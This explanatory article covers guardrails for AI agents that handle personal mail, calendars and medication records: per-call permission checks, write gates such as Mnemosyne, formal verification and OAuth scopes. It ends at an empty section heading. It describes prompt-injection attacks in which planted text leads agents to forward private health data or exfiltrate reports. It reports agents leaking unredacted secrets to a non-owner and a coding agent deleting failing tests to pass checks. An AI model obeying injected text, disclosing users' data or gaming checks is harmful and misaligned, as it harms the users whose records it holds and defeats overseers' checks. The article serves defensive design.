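# Guardrails for AI agents that read and write personal data: permissions, memory boundaries and checks before saving

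## What a personal-data agent does and how it can cause harm

A personal-data agent is an AI program that works on one person's private records. It can search their mail, move entries in their calendar, edit a list of their medicines or keep notes about them for later. It runs on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot on its own only returns text, while an *agent* carries out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Guardrails are limits that other software places on what the agent can read, remember, disclose and change.

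Consumers can already use personal-data agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced agents that schedule meetings, arrange travel and help with budgets (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In November, Google made a similar feature, Tasks in Gemini, free in six countries and connected it more deeply to Workspace, its mail, calendar and document software (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Such products need private data to work. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) explains that the privacy risk is hard to design away because an assistant cannot send someone's mail without their email credentials or check them in for a flight without their date of birth.

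### One assistant, one task

In this invented example, an assistant has access to one person's mail, calendar, contacts, medication list and saved memories. The user asks it to move a cardiology appointment and to update the medication list from the clinic's letter. The appointment is at 10:00 on Tuesday 9 March, and the clinic has offered Thursday 18 March instead. In the letter, the cardiologist raises the dose of bisoprolol, a heart medicine, from 2.5 mg to 5 mg once a day and changes no other medicines. The saved memories are the assistant's *long-term memory*, which is information that an agent saves about a user and can retrieve in later conversations. One saved memory is that the user prefers mornings.

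The model has no direct contact with any of these records. Some of the text it produces takes the form of a *tool call*, a structured request to run one operation, such as reading a message or changing a calendar entry. The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, receives the tool calls and carries them out. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." The work proceeds in a loop:

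1. The user makes the request. The runtime sends it to the model with a list of tools, including each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call: search the mail for messages from the cardiology clinic.
3. The runtime runs the search and finds the letter.
4. The runtime sends the letter's text back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model returns another tool call, perhaps to change the calendar entry. The runtime carries it out and sends back the result, and the cycle continues until the model returns an ordinary answer.

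OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip and warns developers that one response may contain several tool calls. The round trip can also start without the user. The office assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) stays inactive until an event, such as an incoming email or calendar invitation, triggers it. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore activate such an agent.

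Between steps 2 and 3, the tool call is only data inside an ordinary program, which can inspect or refuse it. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* places validation at this point, before execution. A *proposal* is a change that the model has requested but the runtime has not yet accepted. To *commit* a change is to make it lasting or visible outside the system, for example by saving the new dose or sending an email. The *enforcement layer* is the part of the runtime that allows or refuses tool calls and that the model cannot bypass.

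Developers who build on a commercial model need to know where each tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's program receives a response. A developer's enforcement layer can guard only the calls that pass through it, so the tools for mail, calendar and medicines should run in the developer's own runtime.

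### Four harms

The cardiology task requires one letter, one calendar entry and one list. An assistant that searches the whole mailbox for the word "appointment" may also open messages from a therapist or a divorce lawyer. Reading too much in this way can do harm before any information leaves the system. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents that act against their users' interests, notes that people increasingly give agents pervasive access, such as a whole mailbox to schedule meetings, and that an agent can then infer things the user never stated, even without an attacker. The traditional remedy is *least privilege*, giving a program only the access its present task needs. This depends on permissions with a narrow *scope*, the set of records and operations that a permission covers. According to New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory*, users usually have to either grant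 sweeping authority or lose the function.

Most people would call disclosure to the wrong party a privacy breach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on computer security, defines privacy as a person's ability to decide "whether, when, and to whom" their information is released. An agent can take that decision away even when nobody tricks it. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers planted secrets in the mailbox of an agent's owner. When another person asked the agent for the message bodies and a summary of each, it returned them unredacted, including a Social Security number and a bank account number.

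Disclosure can also be much less visible. The 2026 survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* considers a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction and later uses it to propose an appointment. The booking service receives the chosen time but not the restriction, and the company hosting the memory can see that the assistant looked something up. New America gives a similar example of an agent that infers a person's health from a calendar entry and passes the inference to an unrelated service.

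The remaining harms concern writing. The assistant can save something false, such as a bisoprolol dose of 50 mg where the cardiologist wrote 5 mg. It can also destroy or alter a correct record, for example by deleting the old entry to move the appointment and then failing to create the new one. Agents have already deleted users' real files. One mistaken edit can do both kinds of damage, since overwriting a correct dose with a wrong one saves false information and erases the correct information.

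### Mistakes, ambiguity and prompt injection

Any of these harms can happen with or without an attacker. An agent can make a mistake, such as misreading a number, or misinterpret an ambiguous request. It can also be misled by *prompt injection*, in which the model wrongly follows text in a message, file or web page as an instruction. The table gives an example of each of these causes from the cardiology task.

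| Harm | Honest mistake | Ambiguous request | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too much | A loose search opens a therapist's messages | "Check what the doctors wrote" leads the agent through ten years of mail | A line in a newsletter directs the agent to open bank statements |
| Disclosing to the wrong party | The agent picks the wrong "Dr Shah" from the contacts | "Let people know I've moved it" sends the reason for the visit to colleagues | A message posing as an insurer's asks the agent to forward the letter |
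| Saving something false | The agent enters 5 mg as 50 mg | "Update the list from the letter" when the mailbox holds two letters, one out of date | Hidden text in an attachment tells the agent to record a medicine as stopped |
| Destroying or altering a record | The agent deletes the old appointment and fails to create the new one | "Clear Thursday for it" deletes the day's other entries | An invitation's description tells the agent to erase the clinic's messages |

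Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden sentence as an instruction. Developers can make attacks harder by marking off the untrusted text or training models to give it less weight. David C doubts that any such method will ever remove the problem completely, and advises designers to assume that a successful injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools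 could do.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a paper from the team behind the personal health assistant Kicker, describes an experiment close to the cardiology task. The researchers placed two messages in a synthetic mailbox. One, from a clinic, contained a blood-pressure reading and a change of dose. The other claimed that reimbursement required forwarding the visit summary to an outside benefits processor. The owner had asked only for routine handling of the inbox. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, drafted a message to the outsider containing private health details in two out of three runs when given instructions that the team had deliberately made riskier. After the team's procedure repaired the instructions, the model drafted no such message in three runs, and it still summarised the mail and asked the owner before sharing anything.

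Three runs are very few, and the test system could save drafts but not send them. The team's larger comparison had 84 attack runs for each set of instructions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the repair cut violations from nine to zero, and a broad rule written by hand did equally well. With Qwen3-14B and stronger attacks, a repair carried over from a related model cut violations from 58 to 15. Good instructions help, but how much depends on the model and the attack, and a sizeable share of the attacks in the harder test still succeeded.

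An attacker may not need to give the assistant instructions to corrupt a user's records. Suppose somebody forges a letter from the clinic that lists a dose of 50 mg, and the user asks the assistant to save the dose. The assistant does what the user asked and saves false information. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the forgery because the letter contains none. Catching it would require some knowledge of where the letter came from or what doses are plausible.

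### Why a wrong write outlasts a wrong answer

If the assistant wrongly tells the user that the new dose is 50 mg, the user is the person best placed to notice the error, and may remember the letter and object. If it instead saves 50 mg to the medication list, the number is separated from the conversation that produced it, and a month later it looks like every other entry. The assistant reads it when the user asks about a new painkiller, and a pharmacist may read it too, but neither has any particular reason to reopen the letter.

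The design of personal agents strengthens this effect. According to *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on how such agents search their memories, saved memories and settings survive from one session to the next, and systems such as OpenClaw load them back into the text that the model works from, so what an agent saves in one session becomes input to later ones. An attacker can plant a false memory on purpose, which is called memory poisoning, but an agent can also save one after an innocent misreading. Errors also spread between tools within a task. New America gives the example of a misread time zone that passes from one tool through every later step, while each tool has access only to its own narrow part of the work.

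Information can return after the bad entry is deleted. In a separate test, the Kicker team deleted an itinerary entry from an agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After the system had been idle for eleven minutes, an entry with the same information appeared. The system still had the original material and the conversation history, and could extract the fact from them again. The team tested only the deletion of a single entry, not the system's more thorough procedure for forgetting. Even so, a user who corrects a wrong dose in one place may find that the assistant restores the wrong dose from another.

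In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), an essay for the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy, security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes read attacks, in which an adversary tries to learn a person's data, from write attacks, in which an adversary adds to the data or changes it. Security engineers traditionally pursue confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it within reach). Schneier thinks the field handles availability well, is working on confidentiality and has never properly solved integrity. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, an earlier essay on his website, traces this gap to the history of the Web, whose builders first worked to make information available and later to protect personal data as it became valuable.

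Schneier proposes keeping a person's data in a store separate from any AI system. Many sources could add to the store and many models could draw on it. It would be able to prove that its data are accurate, for instance to a bank considering a loan. Users would decide in detail who sees what, and could quickly withdraw access and review who had used the data. The store would have to resist both kinds of attack and still be simple enough for people with no security training. The essay gives no test results, and Schneier discloses working on such a system at a company called Inrupt. Strong authentication keeps strangers from writing to the store, but an assistant that misreads the clinic's letter, or accepts a forged one, still writes with the user's valid permission. A separate store gives engineers a place to check what the assistant writes, but they still have to design those checks.

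### Where the safeguards sit

Those checks lie along the paths between the model and the records. Reading, sending and changing follow different paths:

```
Reading:   records → permission check → memory boundary
           → privacy label → model

Sending:   model → permission check → privacy-label check
           → outside recipient

Changing:  model → permission check → check of the new value
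           → staging → check of the whole task → commit → records

Undoing:   history of earlier versions → recovery → records
```

User consent sets the scope of the permission check on every path. On the reading path, the memory boundary limits which saved memories the agent can retrieve for this task. A privacy label also stays attached to the clinic's letter so that the runtime can recognise its contents if the model later tries to send them somewhere. The label is one use of *provenance*, a record of where information came from and how it has changed since.

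The runtime tests the new dose before saving it, and applies a similar test to anything the agent wants to add to long-term memory. Some of these tests protect an *invariant*, a condition that stored data must meet before and after every change. For the medication list, an invariant might be that each medicine has exactly one current dose. *Staging* means holding changes in a temporary place until the runtime has checked them, so that it can check the new appointment and the new dose together before either takes effect. Recovery comes after the commit and is possible only if the runtime kept the earlier versions.

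Two kinds of check can run at these points. A *deterministic check* is ordinary code that gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same, such as a comparison of a recipient's address with a list of approved ones. An *AI reviewer* is a second model that judges whether to allow an agent's proposed action. It can assess things that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether a message reveals more than the occasion calls for, but it is itself a language model and can be wrong or deceived. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to have the model fill in a value that the code already has. For example, if the runtime already records whose medication list is open, the tool for changing a dose need not take a patient's name from the model, so the model cannot supply the wrong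 one.

The runtime may also be unable to complete a check, for example because the service that verifies the clinic's address is offline. A runtime that *fails closed* then refuses the action. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) recommends more broadly that agents fail into a known safe state. For the medication list, that state is the old list, which still gives 2.5 mg when the cardiologist has prescribed 5 mg. The runtime therefore has to tell the user that it refused the update, so that the user can read the letter and decide whether to change the list.

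Where a check happens matters as much as whether it exists. In another of the Kicker team's tests, an agent with permission only to read a mailbox tried to save a draft in it. The runtime had no check at that point and passed the request on to the simulated mail service. The mailbox stayed unchanged only because the mail service had its own check and refused the request.

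## Why correct records should not depend on a correct model

The mail service needed only the Kicker agent's permissions to refuse its draft, not the reason the agent had tried to save it. A runtime can handle every change to a person's records this way, with the model proposing the change and separate code accepting or refusing it. A model that misreads a letter or follows a planted instruction can then waste the user's time with bad proposals, but it can save only what the rules allow. How far this protects the user depends on how good the rules are and whether anything can bypass them.

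### Instructions and rules

Suppose the developer wants the assistant to move the cardiology appointment and leave the rest of the calendar alone. The easy way is to add an instruction to the prompt (the text that the runtime sends to the model) not to change any other entry. This helps, but the model may still fail to follow the instruction, as one model sometimes did in the Kicker team's tests even with repaired instructions.

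The alternative is a rule in the enforcement layer. When the user picks out the appointment, the runtime stores that entry's identifier. Each time the model returns a tool call to change a calendar entry, ordinary code compares the identifier in the call with the stored one and refuses the call if they differ. Text in an email can't change the result of this check, because the code never reads the email. But if the runtime lets the model search for the appointment and stores the result, the model may find the wrong entry, and the code will then allow changes to that entry and refuse changes to the right one.

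A rule also does not protect the calendar if an assistant can write to it by a route that avoids the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial calls the remedy *complete mediation*, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. An assistant may be able to change one calendar through the calendar tool, a function that accepts invitations, or a background job that keeps the user's phone up to date. A tool for running scripts is another route if a script can find the calendar's password. The Kicker runtime violated complete mediation when it passed the draft on unchecked.

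The same tutorial describes the *protected subsystem*, which makes the principle easier to follow. Only a fixed set of procedures can reach the subsystem's data, and other programs can enter those procedures only at designated points. For the assistant, one small program would hold the only credentials for the calendar. The calendar tool, the invitation function and the background job would have to go through it, and the process that talks to the model would hold no credentials.

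### A small error rate and many writes

All this can look like a lot of trouble to take over a model that is nearly always right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it gets one write in a thousand wrong. If *p* is the chance that a single write is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* writes is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each write independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one saved error in 1,000 writes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An assistant that makes three changes a day reaches 1,000 writes in about eleven months. If a check catches 95% of the wrong writes, the chance that a given write is wrong and still gets saved falls to 0.00005, and the chance of at least one saved error in 1,000 writes falls to about 5%.

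| Error rate per write | Number of writes | Chance of a saved error, no check | Chance with a 95% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% | 5% |

The lower half of the table gives a reason to keep checks even as models improve, contrary to a common objection. A model that makes a tenth as many errors cuts the risk over 1,000 writes from 63% to 10%. But people give more work to a model they trust, and at 10,000 writes the risk is back to 63%. The check and the better model also multiply each other's effect, so improving one is no reason to drop the other.

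Some evidence does support the objection. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) compared agents with no guard, with a hand-coded guard, and with Agenra, their system for checking each tool call against a written policy. Without a guard, planted instructions led the model Qwen to send out a private report in 15 of 20 runs, and either guard cut that to zero. They also tried three configurations of the newer Claude models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in tests built around GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of the 18 attacks succeeded in any configuration, with or without a guard, so the guards brought no security benefit in those tests.

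That is a fair point against spending heavily on guards for a strong model, but 18 attacks are too few to show that the remaining risk is small. A model that fell for one attack in ten would still resist all 18 about 15% of the time, and one of the configurations was exposed to only 12 of them. The cardiology assistant could also save a wrong date without any attacker involved, and attack tests don't cover that kind of error.

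### When errors share a cause

The calculation above treats errors as independent, but real errors often come in groups. An assistant that reads 03/04 as 3 April, when the sender meant 4 March, will misread that sender's other ambiguous dates too. Suppose the 1,000 writes fall into ten batches of 100, and each batch has a 0.1% chance of being wrong throughout. The chance of any error is then about 1% instead of 63%, but the average number of wrong entries is the same, because each error affects 100 entries.

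A check catches fewer errors when its failures share a cause with the model's. If the code that checks a date uses the same faulty date parser as the tool that supplied it, both will give the same wrong day. An AI reviewer that reads the same forged letter as the agent may be deceived too. Suppose a fifth of the errors have a cause that also makes the check fail, and the check catches 95% of the rest. It then catches 76% overall, and the chance of at least one saved error in 1,000 writes rises from 5% to 21%. A good check therefore uses information the model did not supply, such as the clinic's own booking record.

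In the extreme case, a model approves its own work. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) simulated this with five kinds of proposer, which submitted 35 invalid changes and five valid ones. When the proposers judged their own changes, all 35 invalid ones went through, the same as with no check at all. A separate gate rejected those 35 and accepted the five valid ones. Chang and Geng deliberately made the self-judging version permissive to expose the failure, so the test does not estimate how often a real model would approve its own mistakes.

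### Mnemosyne: a gate in front of the records

The gate in that test belongs to Mnemosyne, a system that decides which steps of an AI-generated plan may become lasting records. Databases have long ensured that an accepted change takes effect completely or not at all, and that two simultaneous changes do not corrupt each other. These protections rest on the assumption that a trusted application wrote the request. Chang and Geng drop that assumption and treat every model output as a proposal.

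Mnemosyne keeps accepted changes in a log to which it only ever adds. A correction is a new record that cancels an old one, so the history stays complete. From the log the system works out the current state, leaving out whatever later records have cancelled or replaced. The gate compares each proposal with this state and with a set of executable rules, which Chang and Geng call C. It works through eight steps:

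1. Parse the proposal and refuse it if it is malformed.
2. Check whose records it concerns, whether it repeats an earlier request, and which records it would tie up while in progress.
3. Read the current state, ignoring rejected and unfinished proposals.
4. Apply the rules in C. Among other things, they determine whether the record may move from its present status to the proposed one, whether the proposal relies on out-of-date facts, and whether other records depend on what it would undo.
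5. If the proposal is a repair, require either that it fix the fault or that the evidence of the fault stay available.
6. If a standing reminder set off the proposal, accept first that the reminder is due, and then put the action it suggests through the gate separately.
7. Where two proposals compete for the same records, put them in order or refuse one.
8. Add the accepted change to the log and update the current state in a single operation. If the gate refuses the change, record the reason.

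Step 5 is meant to stop an agent from passing a check by deleting it, which older systems had no reason to expect. A coding agent that has to repair a failing program can delete the failing tests, so that every later check passes. A calendar assistant could similarly delete the warning that two appointments clash. In a test with 20 such repairs, a version without this rule accepted them all. The gate refused all 20 and still accepted eight genuine repairs.

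Chang and Geng illustrate the gate with a family's Thanksgiving. The father is due to land in Boston and collect Grandma on the way home. His flight is delayed, so an agent draws up a new schedule for the afternoon's drives. The schedule is well formed but contains two mistakes. It allows too little time for a rush-hour drive because it reuses the driving time from the original three o'clock plan, and it leaves out Grandma's pickup. The gate rejects the drive because its duration breaks a rule about travel times, and rejects the omission because a schedule cannot silently drop a commitment already in the log. It accepts the workable parts of the new schedule.

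Both refusals depend on rules that someone wrote in advance, not on any understanding of Thanksgiving. If the developers had stored a single driving time for the whole day, the rush-hour drive would have passed the check.

### What the theorem guarantees

The central result is the *authority-separation theorem*. It has three premises:

- Models, and all other sources of plans, can only submit proposals.
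- The log grows only when the gate adds an accepted change.
- The gate accepts only proposals that satisfy C in the current state.

Every record in the log therefore satisfies the rules, however incompetent or dishonest the model is. The proof is by induction on the length of the log. The log starts out empty or with only trusted records. If the first *k* changes satisfy the rules, so do the first *k* + 1, because change *k* + 1 can enter only through the gate, and the gate admits nothing that breaks the rules. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, though a better model gets more useful work through the gate.

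Chang and Geng describe the theorem as "deliberately simple once the gate is trusted". The hard part is making its premises true. Whoever builds the application has to get the rules right, and no write may bypass the gate. They call this second condition gate closure, and it amounts to complete mediation for writes. Mnemosyne is designed and tested to achieve gate closure, but no proof covers its Python code.

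Two small pilots tested the gate with real models. The tasks came from job-shop scheduling, in which several jobs compete for the same machines. Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek each answered ten prompts in each pilot, giving 80 responses in total. In the first pilot, the models planned from scratch. In the second, something went wrong after work had begun, and the models could propose a repair, decline or only observe. The gate required that finished work stay unchanged and that any repair be small. It admitted 24 of the 40 responses in the second pilot and rejected 16. One DeepSeek proposal failed because it changed two steps when the limit was one. The 16 also included a response in which Claude declined a request to roll everything back, so a rejection did not always mean the model had proposed something bad.

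No invalid change entered the log in either pilot. The theorem predicts this for a gate that cannot be bypassed, so the pilots mainly tested whether Chang and Geng had connected the parts properly. They are weaker evidence that rules for someone's mail or medicines would be as easy to write as rules for machines. On a local database, the gate reduced the number of operations per second by only 5.2% to 6.6%.

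### What the rules miss

The guarantee does not cover a wrong change that satisfies every rule. Suppose the assistant moves the cardiology appointment to Thursday 11 March instead of Thursday 18 March. It has changed the right entry, and the new date is in the future, falls on the right weekday and clashes with nothing. If the rules check only these things, the gate accepts the change, the log records it, and the user arrives at the clinic a week early.

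Critics of rule-based guards attribute this to the inability of rules to capture meaning, and they are largely right. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe *Tether*, a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer, and exclude from its scope the attacks they call purely semantic. These attacks break no rule about files, networks or the movement of data, and Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal guard could prevent them without also blocking useful work. A personal assistant could do similar harm by sending the right person a message that contains only permitted facts but gives a false impression.

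Developers can still turn some questions of meaning into questions of fact. Code cannot judge whether the clinic intended 11 March, but it can look up the times that the clinic's booking system is holding for this patient and refuse any date that is not among them. That rule would have caught the error. Questions that code cannot check this way, such as whether a message is misleading, need a person or an AI reviewer. The lookup can also fail, because the booking system may be wrong. Chang and Geng promise only that the log is consistent with the observations the gate has accepted, not that those observations match the physical world.

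Chang and Geng argue that developers need to write few of these rules from scratch, so the gate does not merely move the work from the prompt to the rulebook. Software can derive many rules from descriptions that the application already contains. For example, a table of the states an appointment may pass through implies that nobody can reschedule one that has already taken place. Other rules are single declarations, such as that every appointment must have a start time. Only rules specific to the subject, such as the comparison with the clinic's booking system, need their own code, and these were a small minority in Mnemosyne. However, scheduling is well suited to precise rules, and the share could well be larger for correspondence or health notes.

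### What the rules block

Strict rules also stop legitimate work. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one collection of coding tasks and 5.0% in another. At the higher rate, an assistant that handled twenty harmless tasks a week would be stopped about once a week.

Small changes to a policy can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues altered policies in 67 systematic ways. Twenty-two of the altered policies blocked useful work, five allowed too much, and two did both. Another 31 did not change the verdicts, and the system could not read the remaining seven.

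They also show how a more generous permission can block a task. An agent has two permissions, checked in a fixed order. The first allows one deletion of item B, and the second allows one deletion of item A. Each deletion uses up the first permission that covers it, so the agent can delete A and then B. If the developer widens the first permission to cover either item, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B afterwards. It can instead delete A a second time, which nobody intended.

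Part of the answer to this objection is that a needless refusal does less harm than a wrong change. If the gate wrongly refuses to move the appointment, the user gets a message and can move it by hand, but if it wrongly accepts 11 March, the user may find out only at the clinic. So it makes sense to tolerate a fair number of needless refusals for each wrong change prevented, but not too many, because users who are constantly interrupted may stop reading the messages.

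Before releasing a new policy, developers can also check whether it would block work that the old one allowed. Agenra compares the two policies and tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old one admitted will still go through. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes they had written. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing work and none of the 30 that did not. A certificate does not show that the new policy is safe, because a change can preserve all the old work and still permit new actions, such as sending a report twice instead of once.

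### Who checks the checker?

If the gate has a bug, it might accept what the rules forbid, and the theorem would no longer hold. Ordinary testing tries the code on only some inputs, whereas *formal verification* proves a statement about the code for all inputs, and a computer program checks the proof. The relevant work here verifies the software that enforces the rules, while the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses "verification" for methods that examine an agent's plan.

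In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) give a proof for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model is represented as an empty procedure that may return any action, so the proof has to cover every action the framework can express, including whatever a hostile model would choose.

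The proof connects two descriptions of the system. One is an abstract machine whose every step obeys the safety policy. The other is a detailed model of how the framework works. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states, and that for each step the detailed model can take, the abstract machine has a matching step. Whatever sequence of actions the model produces, the detailed model then obeys the policy throughout. They proved three things about PocketFlow:

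- The agent reads files only under its designated folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops within a fixed number of steps.

These guarantees are useful, but they cover a very small system. PocketFlow's agent can take four types of action, while an assistant for mail, calendar, contacts and medicines would need many more. Moon and Varshney say the next step is to test their method on frameworks with dozens of action types. The method's computing demands may be manageable. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per run, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 2.5 seconds or less.

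The guarantee still depends on parts that the proof takes on trust, including Dafny itself, the code that turns the model's text into an action, the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, and the policy. For example, Moon and Varshney proved that the agent follows a policy of reading only file paths that begin with the path of the permitted folder. On many computers, a path can begin with that folder and then leave it through "..", so the proof keeps the agent inside the folder only if other code correctly resolves such paths first.

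In one of Moon and Varshney's own runs, a proof succeeded without checking anything. The agent retrieved documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list, but the proof template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model writing the specification had the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty because the field did not fit. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list then held automatically, because the record contained no calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three further checks meant to catch worthless specifications, although the proof put no limit on which documents the agent could read. When the team withheld the code, the model entered the document reads in the tool-call field, so the rule applied to them. They suggest a further test to confirm that each safety condition applies to at least one case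 that can occur.

Agenra brings proofs closer to everyday use by having the proved functions themselves check each call before the tool runs. Its core is written in Lean, another language with a proof checker. The surrounding Python code, which translates the policy and carries out the calls, is unproved, as is the behaviour of the tools.

Agenra also shows that a correct checker can allow the wrong actions if its policy is incomplete. In one task, an agent could send the public part of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The first policy required the message to be public and the address to be Alice's, but it did not require the text to come from the report, so any other public text would have passed. Shivakumar and colleagues replayed agents' calls from earlier trials and found five that would have passed because of this omission. They added a rule that the text must come from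 the tool that extracts the report's public fields. The new policy refused all five calls but allowed all six legitimate ways of doing the task. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent first ran it through the extraction tool, and preventing that required another rule.

Tether has a wider scope, with 11 types of action that represent a computer command's effects on files, networks and privileges. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, among other things, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that a refused action leaves the security records unchanged. The wider scope requires them to trust much more software, including the operating system and the code that infers what each command did.

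All of this favours small tools. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms as simple and small as possible, and formal verification adds a practical reason to follow that advice. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers the agent a general command line, the guarantee is reduced to a statement about that one tool. If a calendar tool takes only an entry and a new time, a developer can try to prove something definite, for example that it never alters a different entry. If the tool instead runs any database command the model writes, a proof that the agent used only approved tools would still hold if the agent erased the calendar.

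## Permission checks on each tool call

A permission check decides, for each tool call, whether this agent may carry out this operation on this record for this user. Even a tool that can only move calendar entries can move the wrong one, or move one for somebody who has no right to ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for making this decision at the moment of the call. A valid login shows that the agent can reach the calendar, but not that anyone delegated this particular change to it.

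### One check from start to finish

Once the assistant has read the clinic's letter, the model returns a tool call to move the cardiology appointment. The call contains the entry's identifier and a new start and end on Thursday 18 March. These values are the call's *arguments*. The runtime then takes four steps:

1. Identify the user and the agent. The runtime takes both from the signed-in session and never from the model's text, so an email that claims to come from the user has no effect here.
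2. Find out which record the call concerns, by looking up the identifier in this user's calendar.
3. Compare the operation and its arguments with the rules.
4. Allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

In readable pseudocode, the rule for this task could be:

```
when the agent calls change_event(event_id, changes):

    user  = the person signed in to this session
    event = the entry with event_id in user's calendar

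    if the lookup failed or found nothing:            refuse
    if this agent may not edit user's calendar:       refuse
    if event_id is not the one user picked:           refuse
    if changes touch anything except start and end:   refuse
    if event has other guests:                        ask user
    otherwise:                                        allow
```

The rule includes a line about guests because many calendar programs email them when an event moves, and the runtime can't take an email back. If the cardiology entry has no guests, the call goes through. The rule doesn't limit the date, so a separate check of the new value has to catch a slip such as 11 March. The runtime must also carry out exactly the call it checked, because if the model could alter an argument after the check, the runtime could make a change it hadn't checked.

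The rule "this agent may not edit user's calendar" covers more than one decision. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use. The runtime should therefore allow the calendar edit only if both the user and the operator permit it.

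### Five levels of access

A developer can restrict an agent's actions at five levels, one of which covers *sub-agents* (agents that the main agent starts to do part of its task).

| Level | Question | A limit for the calendar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools can the model call at all? | Mail search and calendar editing, but not mail deletion |
| Current step | Does this step need the tool? | No calendar editing until the agent has found the letter |
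| Arguments | Which values may the call contain? | Only the cardiology entry, and only its start and end |
| Returned data | How much information comes back? | One entry instead of the whole month |
| Inheritance | What may a sub-agent use? | A sub-agent that reads the letter can't edit the calendar |

Developers often implement only the top row. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which restricted the available tools but did not authorise each call by default. For *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of restriction, using a filter that has a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than rules on tool-call arguments did and interfered with more legitimate work. If a task involves sending one email, such a filter must either remove the email tool, which prevents the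 task, or keep it, which allows mail to anyone.

Developers also can't count on the model to choose the narrower tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more power than necessary over 30% of the time.

The access that sub-agents inherit needs a limit that the main agent can't raise. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a ceiling on access for the whole task before the agent has seen any tool output or any text from the project's files. The call that starts a sub-agent must state both the subtask and the access requested for it, and that access can't exceed the ceiling. The same timing would suit the cardiology task, because the letter can't influence the ceiling if the runtime sets it before the agent opens the letter.

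### Access tokens and their scopes

The services that store the records also set their own limits. Most large ones support OAuth, a standard that lets an app use an account without receiving its password. The user signs in on the service's page and approves the access, and the service issues the app a temporary *access token* to send with each request. Every token has one or more scopes, and each scope allows a fixed set of operations.

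These scopes tend to be coarse. Google Calendar divides 37 operations among 17 scopes (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, *MiniScope*, 2025). A scope for editing events usually covers every event in the account, so a token that lets the assistant move the cardiology appointment also lets it move every other event.

Apps can request more access than they use. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion, and found that six requested too much. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector, for example, requested permission scopes covering 12 operations when scopes covering five would have been enough. ChatGPT's Google connectors could also change and delete emails and events, although the interface advertised only read access. The companies may have changed this since late 2025. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models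 to tools, recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

Scopes for health records can be much finer. SMART on FHIR, a standard for connecting apps to medical records, has scopes that name the type of record and the permitted operations for one patient. The scope `patient/MedicationStatement.rs` lets an app read and search the entries for the medicines that the patient takes. It doesn't let the app open the patient's laboratory results, and the app needs another scope, ending in `.u`, to update an entry. The cardiology assistant needs this second scope, though an assistant that only answers questions about medicines could do without it. A token that permits updates doesn't limit the dose, so the cardiology assistant could save 50 mg of bisoprolol instead of 5 mg.

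### Computing the smallest set of scopes

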